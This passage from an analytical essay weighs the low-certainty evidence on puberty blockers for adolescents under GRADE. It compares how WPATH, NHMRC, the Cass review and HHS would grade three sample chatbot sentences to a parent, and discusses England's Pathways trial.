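| Strong evidence shows that two treatments work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is more harmful | Against the more harmful one |
| Strong evidence shows a modest benefit, but weak evidence suggests a possible catastrophe | Against the treatment |

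Supporters of medical transition might appeal to the exception for life-threatening conditions, because transgender adolescents have a raised risk of suicide. They would need some evidence that treatment reduces deaths, and the McMaster team had very low certainty about whether it does. Most patients are also not in immediate danger, so the exception could at best cover a few.

Opponents might invoke the exception for serious harm. It fits removing a minor's ovaries or testes but fits puberty blockers poorly, because McMaster had very low certainty about even the best-studied harm, reduced bone density. HHS's conclusion that clinicians "should refuse" the drugs is as firm as a strong recommendation against them and would be hard to justify under GRADE. HHS can answer that it relied on an ethical argument and wasn't writing a guideline.

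The Endocrine Society's panel used "recommend" rather than the weaker "suggest" in its advice on hormones for adolescents, although it rated the evidence as low quality. The wording is easier to defend if the panel was insisting on the safeguards, such as confirming that the patient can consent, more than on the hormones themselves.

GRADE's rules easily allow a conditional recommendation for blockers, such as Australia's, or a conditional one against them. GRADE panels can also advise using a treatment only in research, if a study could reduce the uncertainty at a reasonable cost, which is close to what Cass and the Swedish board did. RAND suggests that bodies writing standards of care use GRADE's Evidence to Decision framework, which covers the certainty of evidence along with other considerations such as values and feasibility. Readers could then see where two panels differ, but the panels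 would still have to choose how to weigh those considerations.

### Whether other care for children rests on similar evidence

Supporters of medical transition often say much of paediatrics rests on weak evidence too. Gidmk cites a 2023 review of Ireland's national clinical guidelines in which about half of the recommendations relied on evidence of low or very low certainty. If that is typical, an auditor should fail a chatbot that says doctors never recommend treatments on weak evidence.

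The Irish figure covers national guidelines in general, so it doesn't establish the claim about children. It also counts all recommendations equally, regardless of how much is at stake. A panel may have little evidence for advising a follow-up appointment, but the patient loses little if the advice is wrong. A fair comparison would cover only treatments for minors that may have permanent effects, and count how many of them doctors routinely offer on low-certainty evidence. Neither side seems to have produced that count.

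Opponents also overstate their case. Genspect NZ claims that a precautionary approach is the norm "in all other areas of paediatric practice", but doctors often prescribe drugs to children for uses that regulators have not approved, because companies test many drugs only on adults. They may do so cautiously, but they don't always wait for proof.

The comparison would not settle the dispute even with better figures. Someone who learns that many other treatments have equally weak support could conclude that blockers are acceptable, or that doctors should be more careful with the other treatments too. But the comparison can still be used to test consistency. Someone who would forbid blockers because the evidence is of low certainty, but accepts other treatments that are equally uncertain and risky, needs another reason for the difference.

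### Three sentences a chatbot might write

These arguments affect how an auditor can mark a reply. Consider three sentences a chatbot might write to the parent of an eligible 13-year-old:

- **Certainty:** "The evidence that puberty blockers improve mental health is of low or very low certainty."
- **Benefit:** "Puberty blockers reduce distress in adolescents with gender dysphoria."
- **Advice:** "You should let your child start puberty blockers."

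| Sentence | WPATH | NHMRC | Cass | HHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Probably correct, though SOC-8 gives no rating | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Benefit | Correct | Too confident | Too confident | Too confident |
| Advice | Acceptable if the child wants them | Too firm | Wrong outside research | Wrong |

Only the sentence about certainty has an answer key that most sides could accept. A few reviewers, such as the South African team, might object, so the auditor should record whose rating the key follows. The sentence about benefit passes under WPATH and fails under the other three. The opposite claim, that blockers do not reduce distress, would fail under all four, because weak evidence can't support it either.

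The chatbot could make its claim about benefit easier to grade by writing, "Some patients may feel less distress, but researchers are very unsure." An auditor could accept that under most standards, because it states the possible benefit and how certain it is. Softening the advice to "You could consider them" would help less. Under the HHS standard, the drugs still shouldn't be offered, and under the Cass standard, the auditor would still need to know whether the family had access to a research study.

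The chatbot could also let the family weigh the benefits and risks: "If avoiding unwanted physical changes matters more to you than the unknown long-term risks, you may prefer treatment." An auditor could then mark this answer under the value-judgement part of the Leeds rubric.

### Studies that could change the ratings

England's Pathways trial is the most likely source of better evidence on puberty blockers. Half the participants would start the drugs at once and the other half after a year, according to Sugg. *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial*, from Britain's medicines regulator (MHRA), lists the outcomes as quality of life, mental health, physical development, cognitive function and gender-related distress.

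Randomly assigning patients would address the main weakness of earlier studies, since supportive parents and other advantages should be spread across both groups. Evidence from the trial would start at high certainty under GRADE, but reviewers might lower the rating because patients would know whether they were taking the drugs. Those told to wait could feel worse from disappointment, which would make the drugs appear more effective than they are.

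The trial can compare treated and untreated patients for only a year, because the untreated group then starts treatment too. A year may be enough to detect a change in distress, but it is too short to study adult fractures, fertility or regret. If most participants go on to take hormones, as earlier patients did, researchers will also have trouble later separating the effects of hormones from those of the trial treatment.

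One concern behind the trial's pause in February was the minimum age. Evangelicals Now's *Puberty-blockers age plan blasted* (2026) reports that the regulator, the MHRA, had warned that it should rise from 10 to 14, and presents the organisers' choice of 11 as contradicting that advice. But the MHRA later approved the revised plan after consulting independent experts, with clearer rules for stopping treatment if problems appeared with bone health or cognition.

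On 20 August, Evangelicals Now's *Puberty blockers plan ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that the High Court had rejected a legal challenge to the trial. No public report appears to confirm that anyone has joined since.

HHS doubts that such a trial would be ethical, while Cass argues that more children will be harmed without it (Wetherill, 2026, *Hilary Cass says Pathways trial crucial for children's health*). *Transgender children and young people* calls it impractical to recruit young people with intense gender dysphoria to a controlled trial. Promising everyone treatment within a year may make them more willing to join, but it also shortens the comparison.

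Researchers could track former patients' later outcomes through health records, as Cass tried to do. Gidmk suggests a large observational study with carefully chosen comparison patients and statistical methods designed to estimate cause and effect. Such a study could improve the evidence on suicide, fractures and hospital treatment, though the groups might still differ in ways the records don't show. To measure regret, researchers would have to contact people directly, including those who left the clinic unhappy.

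Better studies could change p in the earlier calculation, but they can't determine H or B. Suppose Pathways found a moderate fall in distress and a small loss of bone density, both with high certainty. A family that feared permanent physical changes might choose the drugs, while one that feared a fracture in later life might not. Researchers also can't observe the same child both with and without treatment, so parents still wouldn't know how their own child's identity would have developed otherwise. Even with a more precise estimate of bone loss, legislators would still have to decide whether a 13-year-old may accept these risks.
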